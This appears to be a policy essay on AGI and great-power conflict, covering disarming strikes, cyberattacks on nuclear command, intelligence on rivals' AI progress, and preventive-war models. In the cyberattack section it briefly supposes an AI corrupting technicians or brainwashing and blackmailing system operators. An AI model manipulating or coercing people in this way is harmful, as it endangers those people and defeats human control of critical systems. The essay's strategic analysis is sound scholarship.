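Fearon thinks that a near-perfect missile defence is even harder to achieve than a disarming strike, because the state under attack can design new weapons to evade it. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably. Other weapons can travel partway around the Earth in orbit and approach from an unexpected direction. Cheap decoys could exhaust the interceptors. If the attacker's hackers learned to interfere with missiles in flight, that state's engineers could program the targets in advance and cut all contact after launch, but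 they could not then call a missile back.

Nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it is worried about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, perhaps along existing drug-trafficking routes. Ukraine has already done something similar with drones, which it hid deep inside Russia and used to attack Russian airfields. Building an AI that could search every lorry and shipping container would be very difficult, and it would have to be running before the first bomb arrived.

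### Cyberattack on command systems

A cyberattack might seem like an easier way to disarm an enemy. If it kept the order to retaliate from reaching launch crews, the attacker would not need to find every submarine. A cyberattack would also require no new satellites or missiles, so it is the wonder weapon a state could have soonest after building AGI.

Fearon expects states to air-gap their nuclear command systems more strictly, meaning that they would separate them further from outside networks. Some communications have to travel by radio, but strong encryption and random codes that the sender and receiver keep on paper can protect them. Weisiger says that an AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. He may be right, but air gaps sometimes fail. The Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached computers that had no internet connection. An AI might look for a corrupt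 technician or tamper with a replacement part. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among a country's five biggest problems in that case.

Nuclear weapons themselves are hard to hack because they are old and simple. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and law, points out that the first atomic bombs contained no computers, and for this reason doubts that AGI could eliminate nuclear deterrence.

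Even a successful cyberattack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily, because engineers would find the fault or send orders another way. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then, which would also require a physical attack. Together, the two are more dangerous than either alone. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to take over an early-warning system but could make its operators doubt or delay. Missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. If officers spent that time deciding whether to trust their screens, a ten-minute disruption would be enough to prevent a response before the missiles hit.

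The defender could give its crews orders in advance. British submarines already carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed, so they could still fire if an attack cut off communication from London. The attacker also could not test its cyberattack without revealing it, and the defender might then repair the weakness or plant a false one for the attacker to find.

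### Conventional war

If nuclear deterrence survives, the first state with AGI could still gain military dominance below the nuclear level. This would matter most against countries without nuclear weapons and in disputes that neither side considers worth a nuclear war. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, which conquered Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. For the United States and China, the obvious case is Taiwan.

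AI could make conventional weapons faster and more accurate. American ships and air bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and if China had such weapons first, it might be able to destroy them early in an attack on Taiwan. The United States could reduce the danger by dispersing and moving its forces, but a sudden Chinese lead would leave less time to do so.

Fearon thinks the technology would help the defender if both sides had it. Attacking troops have to move in the open, where sensors can detect them and drones can hit them, while defending troops can stay under cover. This would make an invasion of Taiwan harder.

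Hacking could have a similar effect, since a general who suspected hackers were in his systems would be less willing to start a complicated operation. But a side that could disable the enemy's systems while protecting its own could win battles quickly. Fearon does not know whether such a one-sided advantage is realistic, and this is probably the most important uncertainty in his account of conventional war.

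A sufficiently intelligent commander might also win by planning better. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, in which a move looks good until several steps later. If one side's AI can reliably plan twelve steps ahead and the other's only eight, it can set a trap that closes on the tenth step, so a modest difference in ability might have a large effect. Weisiger is sceptical, because opponents in war deliberately behave unpredictably, and even a perfect strategist would often lose to chance. Germany outwitted France in 1940, but if the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the German army and surrounded it. Weisiger argues that an AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

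Speed is a more plausible advantage. *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an essay in Small Wars Journal, predicts that AI will control the decisive early battles of future wars and that any military that insists on human supervision will lose. That could be true of a thirty-second fight between two drone swarms, but it is less convincing for a campaign lasting months, in which fuel and ammunition have to arrive and the enemy has time to adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and ordinary nets. Weisiger expects AI-directed forces to lose equipment quickly too, so how fast factories could replace it would limit what those forces could do.

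Cheap technology might reduce the first state's advantage. Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI are letting smaller states and armed groups hit the United States in ways they could not before, and describes the conflict with Iran as America's first experience of this. His argument is about today's AI, which spreads quickly, so it would apply less to an AGI that one state kept secret.

Production may matter more than any single invention. Fearon thinks AGI's most important military effect could be to make one country's arms industry radically more efficient than everyone else's. But this would require thousands of decisions by companies, officials and officers who want different things, and intelligence alone would not make them agree. The former US navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well an organisation absorbs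 it. He compared a military that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI could cause strategic surprise only once a military had built it into its capabilities.

This delay between invention and use matters because current leads are short. If the United States builds AGI six months before China but needs three years to field the weapons it invents, China will have AGI long before those weapons are ready and could spend most of those three years working on countermeasures. The leader would keep its advantage only if AI sped up factories as much as research, or if its lead in AI kept growing, as it might in an intelligence explosion.

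Software is the exception, because a state can use it almost at once. In the first months after AGI, the leading state would probably be much better at hacking, analysis and planning, but it would have the same ships, missiles and satellites as before. It could do a great deal of harm with its new abilities, but those months would be a poor time to attempt a disarming strike.

### Fearon's limits and the AI of 2026

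AI has improved a lot since Fearon published his chapter in September 2025, but his argument depends on limits that he thinks will hold for any AI, including superintelligence. He says no AI can break the laws of physics, predict a coin toss that happens in private, foresee the outcome of very complex events, or make large numbers of people cooperate smoothly. He argues that without some limits, people can answer every countermeasure by imagining a still more powerful AI, which makes useful discussion of policy impossible.

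AI's most striking results have been in mathematics and science. By June 2026, Pimpale notes, OpenAI had used AI to make discoveries in both mathematics and physics. Pimpale takes this as a sign that AI will also automate the engineering behind new weapons. Fearon had already allowed for progress on well-defined problems such as chess and protein folding. Proving a theorem is also a well-defined problem, because a mathematician or a computer can check each step. But nobody can be sure that a plan to destroy every Chinese missile truck works without carrying it out. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI could plan such an attack, though it makes it more plausible that AI could design better radar or find a useful new material.

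Geist's argument that sensor fusion is intractable looks weaker than Fearon's point about testing. Intractability results often concern the hardest cases of a problem, and many depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. An attacker might also need only an approximate answer. Missing information is harder to overcome, because a better algorithm cannot find a submarine that has left no trace in the data. Better sensors might detect it, so the dispute over submarines depends more on oceanography and satellites than on the AI's ability.

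Fearon's limit still applies to forecasting. Pruet and colleagues report that AI can now predict world events about as accurately as experts. But experts are not very good at predicting wars, and no leader would risk a capital city on their forecasts.

The results hardest to reconcile with Fearon's argument are in hacking. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at finding software vulnerabilities, as evidence that AI could disrupt early-warning systems. The British tests of Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro also showed that AI can attack simulated computer networks. Nuclear command systems are much better protected than those networks, and outsiders cannot reach their most important parts over a network. But software runs much of the rest of a modern military, where the first state with AGI might gain a large advantage within weeks.

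## Could an intelligence service tell that a rival is close?

An intelligence service could count a rival's large data centres fairly accurately. It would find it much harder to learn what the rival's best model can do, which it would need to know before warning that AGI was months away.

### What outsiders can observe

Data centres are the easiest part of an AI project to find. A large one needs a huge amount of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Analysts can estimate its capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite pictures. Cottier and Bye did this for Huawei's data centre, but the top of their plausible range was about four times the bottom.

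Satellites also cannot show what the chips are doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give two invented examples of how an AI company might divide its compute. In one, 66% goes to making models more capable. In the other, 20% does, and 51% goes to serving customers. Both companies could be using identical buildings. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job so that auditors can see how the compute is used, but a rival would have to agree to that.

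Chip purchases give earlier warning, because a state has to buy chips before it can use them. Analysts can trace these purchases through customs records, company accounts and suppliers, though smuggled chips and chips rented abroad are harder to track. The purpose of a purchase may also be unclear. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, gives an example in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025): American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

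Military purchases are sometimes public. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, draws on thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. It shows that the military wanted AI for every domain of war, particularly to combine data and speed up decisions. Such requests show what officers want, which may be very different from what they have, and a private laboratory working on AGI would not publish any.

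Staff movements can reveal a secret project. In 1943 many leading American physicists left their universities for a secret laboratory in New Mexico, and a similar disappearance of AI researchers today would be a strong hint. Smaller changes are ambiguous. In early 2025 the Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. They may have been protecting secrets, or just worried that the researchers would be arrested.

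An intelligence service can also learn from a rival's decision to stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their model weights, American analysts would lose their best evidence and might suspect a breakthrough, though the companies might have stopped only because they wanted to charge for their models.

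American companies keep their weights secret but have begun to publish some internal measurements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had released its own record a month earlier. A Chinese analyst can use these records to see how quickly the underlying models are improving. But they leave out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems by trial and error, so the finished system could be much more capable than its loss suggests.

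Intercepted communications might show what a laboratory's managers tell their government, including dates and plans, but decrypting them can take a long time. American codebreakers did not decrypt a 1944 Soviet telegram listing Manhattan Project scientists until December 1946. A two-year delay would be far too long if the rival were months from AGI.

A human source in the laboratory could explain what the numbers mean and say whether colleagues believe them. But the source might be mistaken, lying for money or working for the other side. A careful laboratory would also let only a few people see its best model.

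Stolen files vary in how much they reveal about a rival's progress. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Those files would help someone build a data centre but reveal little about Google's next model. Stolen weights would be the best evidence, because a government could run the model and test it. That government would also have its own copy, so it would have less reason to attack.

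### What stays hidden

Satellite pictures can't show a better algorithm, which might be a few pages of code that a dozen people have seen. DeepSeek built its R1 model, published in January 2025, with far less computing infrastructure than American companies used for similar models. Arnold cites a report in The Cipher Brief that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations were surprised, which suggests that American intelligence had not warned them. Yet DeepSeek had described an earlier model, V3, and its low training cost in a public paper the month before, so the failure was partly a lack of attention to public information.

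An intelligence service can also miss models that a company has not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes models so powerful that many employees doubt anyone can release them safely. A rival that tests only public models will underestimate how far these companies have come. Chinese officials can learn from the report that stronger models exist, but not how much stronger they are.

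Even analysts who knew about a training run might not know its purpose. A plant that enriches uranium to 90% has few uses apart from weapons and naval reactors, but the same AI model might both answer customers' questions and look for weaknesses in a power grid. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require intrusive access to a state's economic and military secrets. Sometimes even the developers will not know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it.

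An unusual inspection in October 2026 suggests that the question is hard to answer even from inside an AI company. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This is arguably what a rival most needs to know, since an intelligence explosion would begin with AI doing AI research. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A foreign intelligence service would usually have much less evidence than METR did.

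Companies could make it easier to judge how close a rival is by publishing more about their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Foreign governments could use these figures, as could the public. But governments would have to decide whether to believe the figures, and a company with something to hide could choose not to publish them.

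### Why compute is becoming a weaker sign

A lack of enormous amounts of compute is weaker evidence than it used to be that a state is not close to AGI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated.

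An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The central estimate for Huawei's data centre is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which would take roughly 36 days to perform 10^26 operations. Huawei could probably have trained most of the 2026 Claude models there in that time if it had known how. With 20,000 chips, the same run would take about five months, and a data centre of that size is much easier to overlook among ordinary ones.

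In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, called the figure bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. The most capable ones may have used more.

Data centres are also still worth watching. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements to algorithms help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A state that stole such a method but had few chips would gain little from it. Parrack argues that developers also need chips for experiments and AI researchers, not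 just for the final training run. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Most large data centres do ordinary work, so finding one was never good evidence that a state was close to AGI. The lack of one used to be good evidence that a state was not close. It is still some evidence, but it gets weaker each year as algorithms improve.

### Can states deter one another if they cannot see clearly?

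Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It can work only if each state notices when its rival is making a bid for AI dominance. Arnold thinks both the United States and China are likely to get this wrong. Either might miss a breakthrough and let the other achieve dominance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack.

Arnold argues that governments would rely too much on chips and data centres to judge how close a rival is, and that progress could come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. American analysts would have to watch several Chinese laboratories at once, some with more than one site. Their spying could make relations worse, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its secrets as well. China would also have a reason to pretend to be further behind than it was, to avoid sabotage.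 Arnold thinks a frightened government with unclear evidence might decide that waiting was more dangerous than attacking. A rival that expected this might attack first.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a rival probably could tell, with China watching the United States as its main case. China is good at espionage, and American laboratories probably cannot keep its spies out. An intelligence explosion would be fast by historical standards but would probably still take months or years, which would give China time to notice. A sudden leap is possible but would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

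Delaney also argues that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia is still more careful than it would be if it knew nobody would shoot. Similarly, American leaders might hold back because they did not know what would provoke China.

This reply is convincing that China could probably tell American AI was improving very fast. But a vague threat can deter without anyone deciding when to carry it out. An attacker has to choose a particular month, and being wrong by a year could mean attacking too late or starting a war for nothing. The reply is also weaker when the United States is the one judging China's progress. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, although their open models give American analysts something to study.

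### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is within a year of AGI. Its warning system raises the alarm 80% of the time when a rival is that close and 10% of the time when it is not. If the alarm goes off, the chance that the rival is close is about 30%, not 80%.

Imagine 1,000 cases like this one. The rival is close in 50 of them, and the system raises the alarm in 40 of those. In the other 950 the rival is not close, but the system raises the alarm in 95 of them anyway. That makes 135 alarms, of which 40 are right, or about 30%. In symbols, by Bayes' theorem:

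P(close | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

The alarm is still useful because it raises the chance that the rival is close from 5% to 30%. That would justify more spying and perhaps an urgent call to the rival's leaders. But if a government attacked after every such alarm, the rival would not be close about seven times out of ten.

Detecting every real case would barely make the system's alarms more reliable, since they would still be right only about 34% of the time. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% instead would raise the figure to about 81%. Most of the errors come from the many cases in which nothing is happening, so an agency that wants reliable alarms should focus on ruling out innocent explanations.

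A second, independent source would also help. If two independent systems with the same error rates both raised an alarm, they would be right about 77% of the time. But if both systems relied on the same satellite picture or the same informant, the second alarm would add almost nothing. Frequent checks would make false alarms more likely. A service that ran a separate test every month, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, would have about a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

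The example optimistically assumes that the service knows its error rates. Radar engineers can measure theirs by flying aircraft past the radar, but nobody can test an AGI warning system on past AGI projects, because there have been none. The 5% is also a guess, and officials who started at 20% would think the same alarm had about a two-in-three chance of being right. So two analysts could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the rival was probably close.

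### How intelligence services have been wrong before

During the Second World War, the Allies feared, with good reason, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in 1938, Germany had Werner Heisenberg and many other excellent physicists, and it controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a heavy water plant in Norway. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the project remained small. By early 1944 British intelligence believed that no large-scale work was under way. The Americans wanted proof, which they found that November in a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The Allies had inferred a bomb programme from Germany's talent and materials, and from what they would have done in its place.

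The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the test, but scientists had not finished analysing it. The CIA had few sources inside the Soviet Union and relied heavily on estimates of how much uranium the Soviets could obtain. It also did not know how much the Soviet project had learned from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. An analyst who judged China's AI progress by counting its chips, and missed a stolen algorithm, would make much the same mistake.

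In 1981 the Soviet leadership began Operation RYaN, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB told its officers in Western capitals to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise strike, such as lights on late at defence ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. Many officers did not believe an attack was coming, but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. The KGB's main error was to treat dozens of these reports as independent confirmation when they all came from one instruction. It also used a computer model that weighed tens of thousands of factors to compare Soviet and American power. In November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. Historians still argue about how close this came to war.

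In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Part of the case for biological weapons rested on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story and whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question. Part of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq was using for rockets. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, although experts at the Department of Energy had said they were poorly suited to that use. Saddam Hussein made Iraq's weapons programmes harder to assess by staying vague about them, partly to deter Iran.

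The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to do so again. American analysts who failed to warn of DeepSeek's progress might now have a similar reason to exaggerate the next Chinese advance.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can introduce its own errors into intelligence work. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a case from that spring, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American military aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

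Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, so readers had little reason to suspect it was different from any other.

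The account comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China could have responded to a boarding with only a protest. Still, nobody who handled the report caught the error until the operation was about to start.

People often trust AI more than they should. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton School research in which chatbot users spent less and less time checking answers and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong. Researchers at Princeton found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gave those users false confidence. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in ordinary sensors and intelligence systems could mislead leaders making decisions about nuclear weapons, even if no AI is connected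 to the weapons.

A false report about a rival's AI could be harder to catch. Officials could have settled what the ship was carrying by opening the containers, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a Chinese model is close to AGI. But an attack on a data centre would probably take longer to prepare than the boarding of a ship, leaving more time to ask where the report came from.

Leaders might also come to distrust true reports. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned in August that AI-made deception was undermining confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A rival could exploit this by releasing so many fake leaks about its laboratories that analysts dismiss a real one.

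### How agencies are organised for the task

In his CNAS study, Stokes writes that American intelligence has not been set up for technological espionage for decades. During the Cold War, the KGB had a directorate for acquiring Western science and technology. The CIA did create one centre for China and another for technology and other global issues in 2021. But judging a secret model also requires people who know how to train one, and AI companies pay them far more than a government can.

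Stokes recommends technically sophisticated tracking of both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tracks some of that performance by testing Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones. Such tests are far more reliable than guesses based on chip counts, but they cover only models that companies have released, and the unreleased ones would matter most in a crisis.

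Official public assessments have focused more on China's ambitions than on its progress towards AGI. In March 2025 the US intelligence agencies said China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China could gain influence by selling cheap, useful AI around the world, so a president could not learn from this judgement whether a Chinese laboratory is close to AGI. In a defence law that December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a committee on the future of AI, including AGI, and have it study what adversaries are doing.

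Chinese intelligence can collect information more easily. American AI companies publish measurements, their employees talk to reporters, and Arnold describes security at even the biggest American laboratories as shockingly lax. Interpreting the information may be harder because, as Delaney notes, doubts about language models like those of Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States. A Chinese service could therefore obtain an accurate report that an American company was close to AGI and fail to persuade its leaders.

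## Why might a state attack before its rival succeeds?

Leaders who believe the report still have to decide whether to attack. Attacking another nuclear power could lead to the destruction of their own country, but a rational government might take that risk if it does not trust its rival to treat it well once the rival is stronger.

### Why rational states fight at all

Thirty years before he wrote about AGI, James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states so often fight instead of settling their disputes beforehand. Wars end in some kind of settlement, and both sides would be better off if they agreed to it at the start, without fighting.

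Suppose states A and B disagree over a province worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war 60% of the time, and the war would inflict losses worth 0.2 on each side. A can expect 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8 of the province is therefore better for both than war. Such deals exist whenever war inflicts losses.

One reason states might still fight is that each knows things about its own strength that the other does not. They cannot easily resolve this by talking, because each has a reason to exaggerate, and a state that reveals a secret weapon helps its enemy counter it. If A and B both think they would win 75% of the time, each expects 0.55 from a war, and no division of the province can give both that much. AI could make such mistakes more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence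 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A secret cyberattack might also leave one side unaware that its forces no longer work properly, so both could enter a war expecting to win.

The other main reason is a commitment problem, which is a state's inability to bind itself not to use power it will have later. It can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other. Suppose A is stronger today, but B will soon be much stronger. B wants to avoid a war now, so it promises to be generous later. Once B is stronger, it will have little reason to keep its promise, and no court can enforce it. A knows this, so it may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, fear of the peace terms it would have to accept later can be enough to make A attack, even if it doesn't expect B to invade.

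Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, preemptive attacks and some conflicts over strategic territory. When power shifts slowly, B can make up for each of A's small losses with a small concession, but if it shifts all at once, B may be unable to offer enough beforehand, even by giving up everything in dispute.

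AGI could create an especially bad commitment problem. States often keep their treaties because others would punish them for cheating, for example by cutting off trade. Nobody could punish a state that had a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese leaders might be happy to live alongside an American superintelligence if they could be sure the United States would share the benefits and leave China alone. But an American promise to do so would depend on the goodwill of every future American government. A Chinese promise would be no more reassuring to the United States. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help countries make binding commitments. But countries would need that help before the crisis, which is likely to come before AGI does.

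### When an attack pays

A two-period version of this argument gives a condition for A to attack:

p − c > (1 − d) + d·max(0, p′ − c)

Here p is A's chance of winning a war now, and p′ is its chance after B has grown stronger. The cost of war, c, is measured as a fraction of the value of what is at stake. The weight A's leaders give to the period after the shift in power is d, which is between 0 and 1, and the weight they give to the period before it is 1 − d.

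The left side is what A can expect from attacking now, and the right side is the most A could get from peace. Before the shift, B can give A everything, which is worth 1 − d. After the shift, B will give A only enough to stop it from fighting, which is p′ − c if A could still gain from a war and nothing otherwise. When the left side is larger, no offer B can make will prevent the attack.

The condition assumes that both states know all the numbers and treat a 50% chance of the prize as worth exactly half the prize. It also assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, and that the shift in power is certain unless A attacks. Finally, it assumes that B cannot make binding promises about the future and will take everything that A cannot fight for.

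Suppose p = 0.6, p′ = 0.1, d = 0.9 and c = 0.2. Attacking is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to A. Waiting is worth at most 0.1, because at best A gets the whole prize for a short time and then nothing. So A attacks, even though it has a 40% chance of losing. Both sides would do better if B could bind itself to give A half of the prize forever, since A would get 0.5 instead of 0.4 and B would get 0.5 instead of 0.2.

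The weight d partly reflects how quickly the shift comes. If B needed many years to turn AGI into military power, more of what A's leaders care about would come before the shift. At d = 0.5, waiting could be worth 0.5 to A, more than the 0.4 from attacking, so B could offer A enough to prevent an attack. The risk of war therefore depends partly on how long a state would take to turn AGI into weapons, which is disputed.

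A would also wait if it expected B to show some restraint. With the original numbers, waiting is the better choice if A expects to keep more than a third of the prize after the shift. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure its rivals, similarly argues that a rival does not need to be certain the leader will spare it, and that slightly more confidence might be enough to keep it from going to war.

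### What nuclear weapons change

If the cost of war, c, rises from 0.2 to 0.6, attacking is worth 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 to A, while waiting can be worth 0.1. A then prefers to wait, even though it expects to get nothing after the shift. With these numbers, A prefers to attack only if c is below 0.5.

The possibility of nuclear retaliation can raise the expected losses from war this far even if retaliation is unlikely. Suppose a war would cause losses of 0.2 without nuclear weapons, where 1 is the value of everything in dispute, and a nuclear exchange would add another 3. A 10% chance of an exchange would then add 0.3 to the expected losses, bringing them to 0.5. B would therefore not have to convince A that retaliation was certain.

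Nuclear weapons also make waiting less dangerous. In the model, a state too weak to win a war gets nothing, but a nuclear state could still refuse demands that threaten its survival. If A expected to keep half of the prize for this reason, waiting would be worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and A would not attack even at c = 0.2. In his chapter for Perry World House, Fearon concludes that the United States has less reason to take extreme measures to stop China from getting AGI first, because China could not use it to coerce a nuclear power very far.

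A's leaders would lose that reassurance if they expected B's AGI to neutralise their nuclear weapons. A war today would still be very destructive, but waiting would once again be worth only 0.1. A might then attack despite losses of 0.45, for a net gain of 0.15. It would have no reason to do so if it expected its arsenal to keep working. So a state might take a large nuclear risk now because it feared losing its deterrent later, even if Fearon is right that AGI could not disarm a nuclear power.

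The threat of retaliation also deters missile strikes much better than it deters small acts of sabotage. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND writes that some attacks must be too small or too ambiguous to bring much risk of a nuclear response, but that nobody can be sure in advance which ones. A government that would never bomb a data centre might therefore still try to hack it.

### The RAND study of preventive attack

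Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They ask what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued, and do not try to predict the technology itself. RAND published the final version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables that the RAND study uses. Three of them are the expected shift in the balance of power (including its size, speed and duration), how well different preventive strategies would work, and what they would cost. In the condition for attack, the size of the shift corresponds roughly to p and p′, its speed to d, the chance of success to p, and the cost to c.

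The fourth variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes war and what the study calls "excessive coercive demands" from a rival that has grown stronger. The simple model assumes such demands, but states fear some countries more than others. For example, an American AGI would shift power away from both China and Canada, but nobody expects Canada to attack American data centres to prevent it.

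Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios in which pressure to stop a rival from gaining AGI could lead to war, and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Even then, leaders would have to believe that force could prevent the shift in power without causing a general war that would be just as bad for them. Burdette and Demelash warn that leaders who believed all of this might gamble on war.

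The study finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, although most discussion of the subject is about a state in second place attacking the leader. A state that already had AGI would have several reasons to attack a rival that was catching up. It would know that AGI was possible and have a better idea of what it could do. It might also have better weapons and defences, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and reduce its own losses.

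Suppose a state with AGI has a 90% chance of winning a war now and a 50% chance once its rival catches up. If its advantage has reduced the cost of war to 0.1 and d is still 0.9, attacking is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The leader therefore attacks, even though it would still be its rival's equal if it waited. But these numbers favor attacking, because the cost would be far higher than 0.1 if the rival's nuclear weapons still worked. The leader's monopoly on AGI might also end before it could build new weapons, so it would be more likely to use cyberattacks than missiles.

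If the United States got AGI first, this finding would make Chinese laboratories the likelier target. American leaders may find that hard to imagine, because they tend to think of an American lead as safe and a Chinese one as dangerous. If China got AGI first, it might attack the United States just as American laboratories were about to catch up.

*Demonstrating Restraint* places Burdette's work at the low extreme of opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme. Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage, which could be a secret cyberattack, whereas Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is for war, which could be rare even if sabotage were common. "Low" is also vague. Most people would call a 3% chance of war between the United States and China low, but a risk of that size would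 be a good reason to change a policy.

The simple model assumes that a rival's rise is certain unless someone attacks, which is particularly doubtful for AGI. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), one of the works Burdette and Demelash build on, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro let the rising state choose whether to arm. If the other state can see what it is doing and would attack, the rising state does not start, so there is no war. War becomes possible when the other state cannot see clearly. The rising state may then gamble on finishing in secret, or the other state may attack a country that was not arming, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

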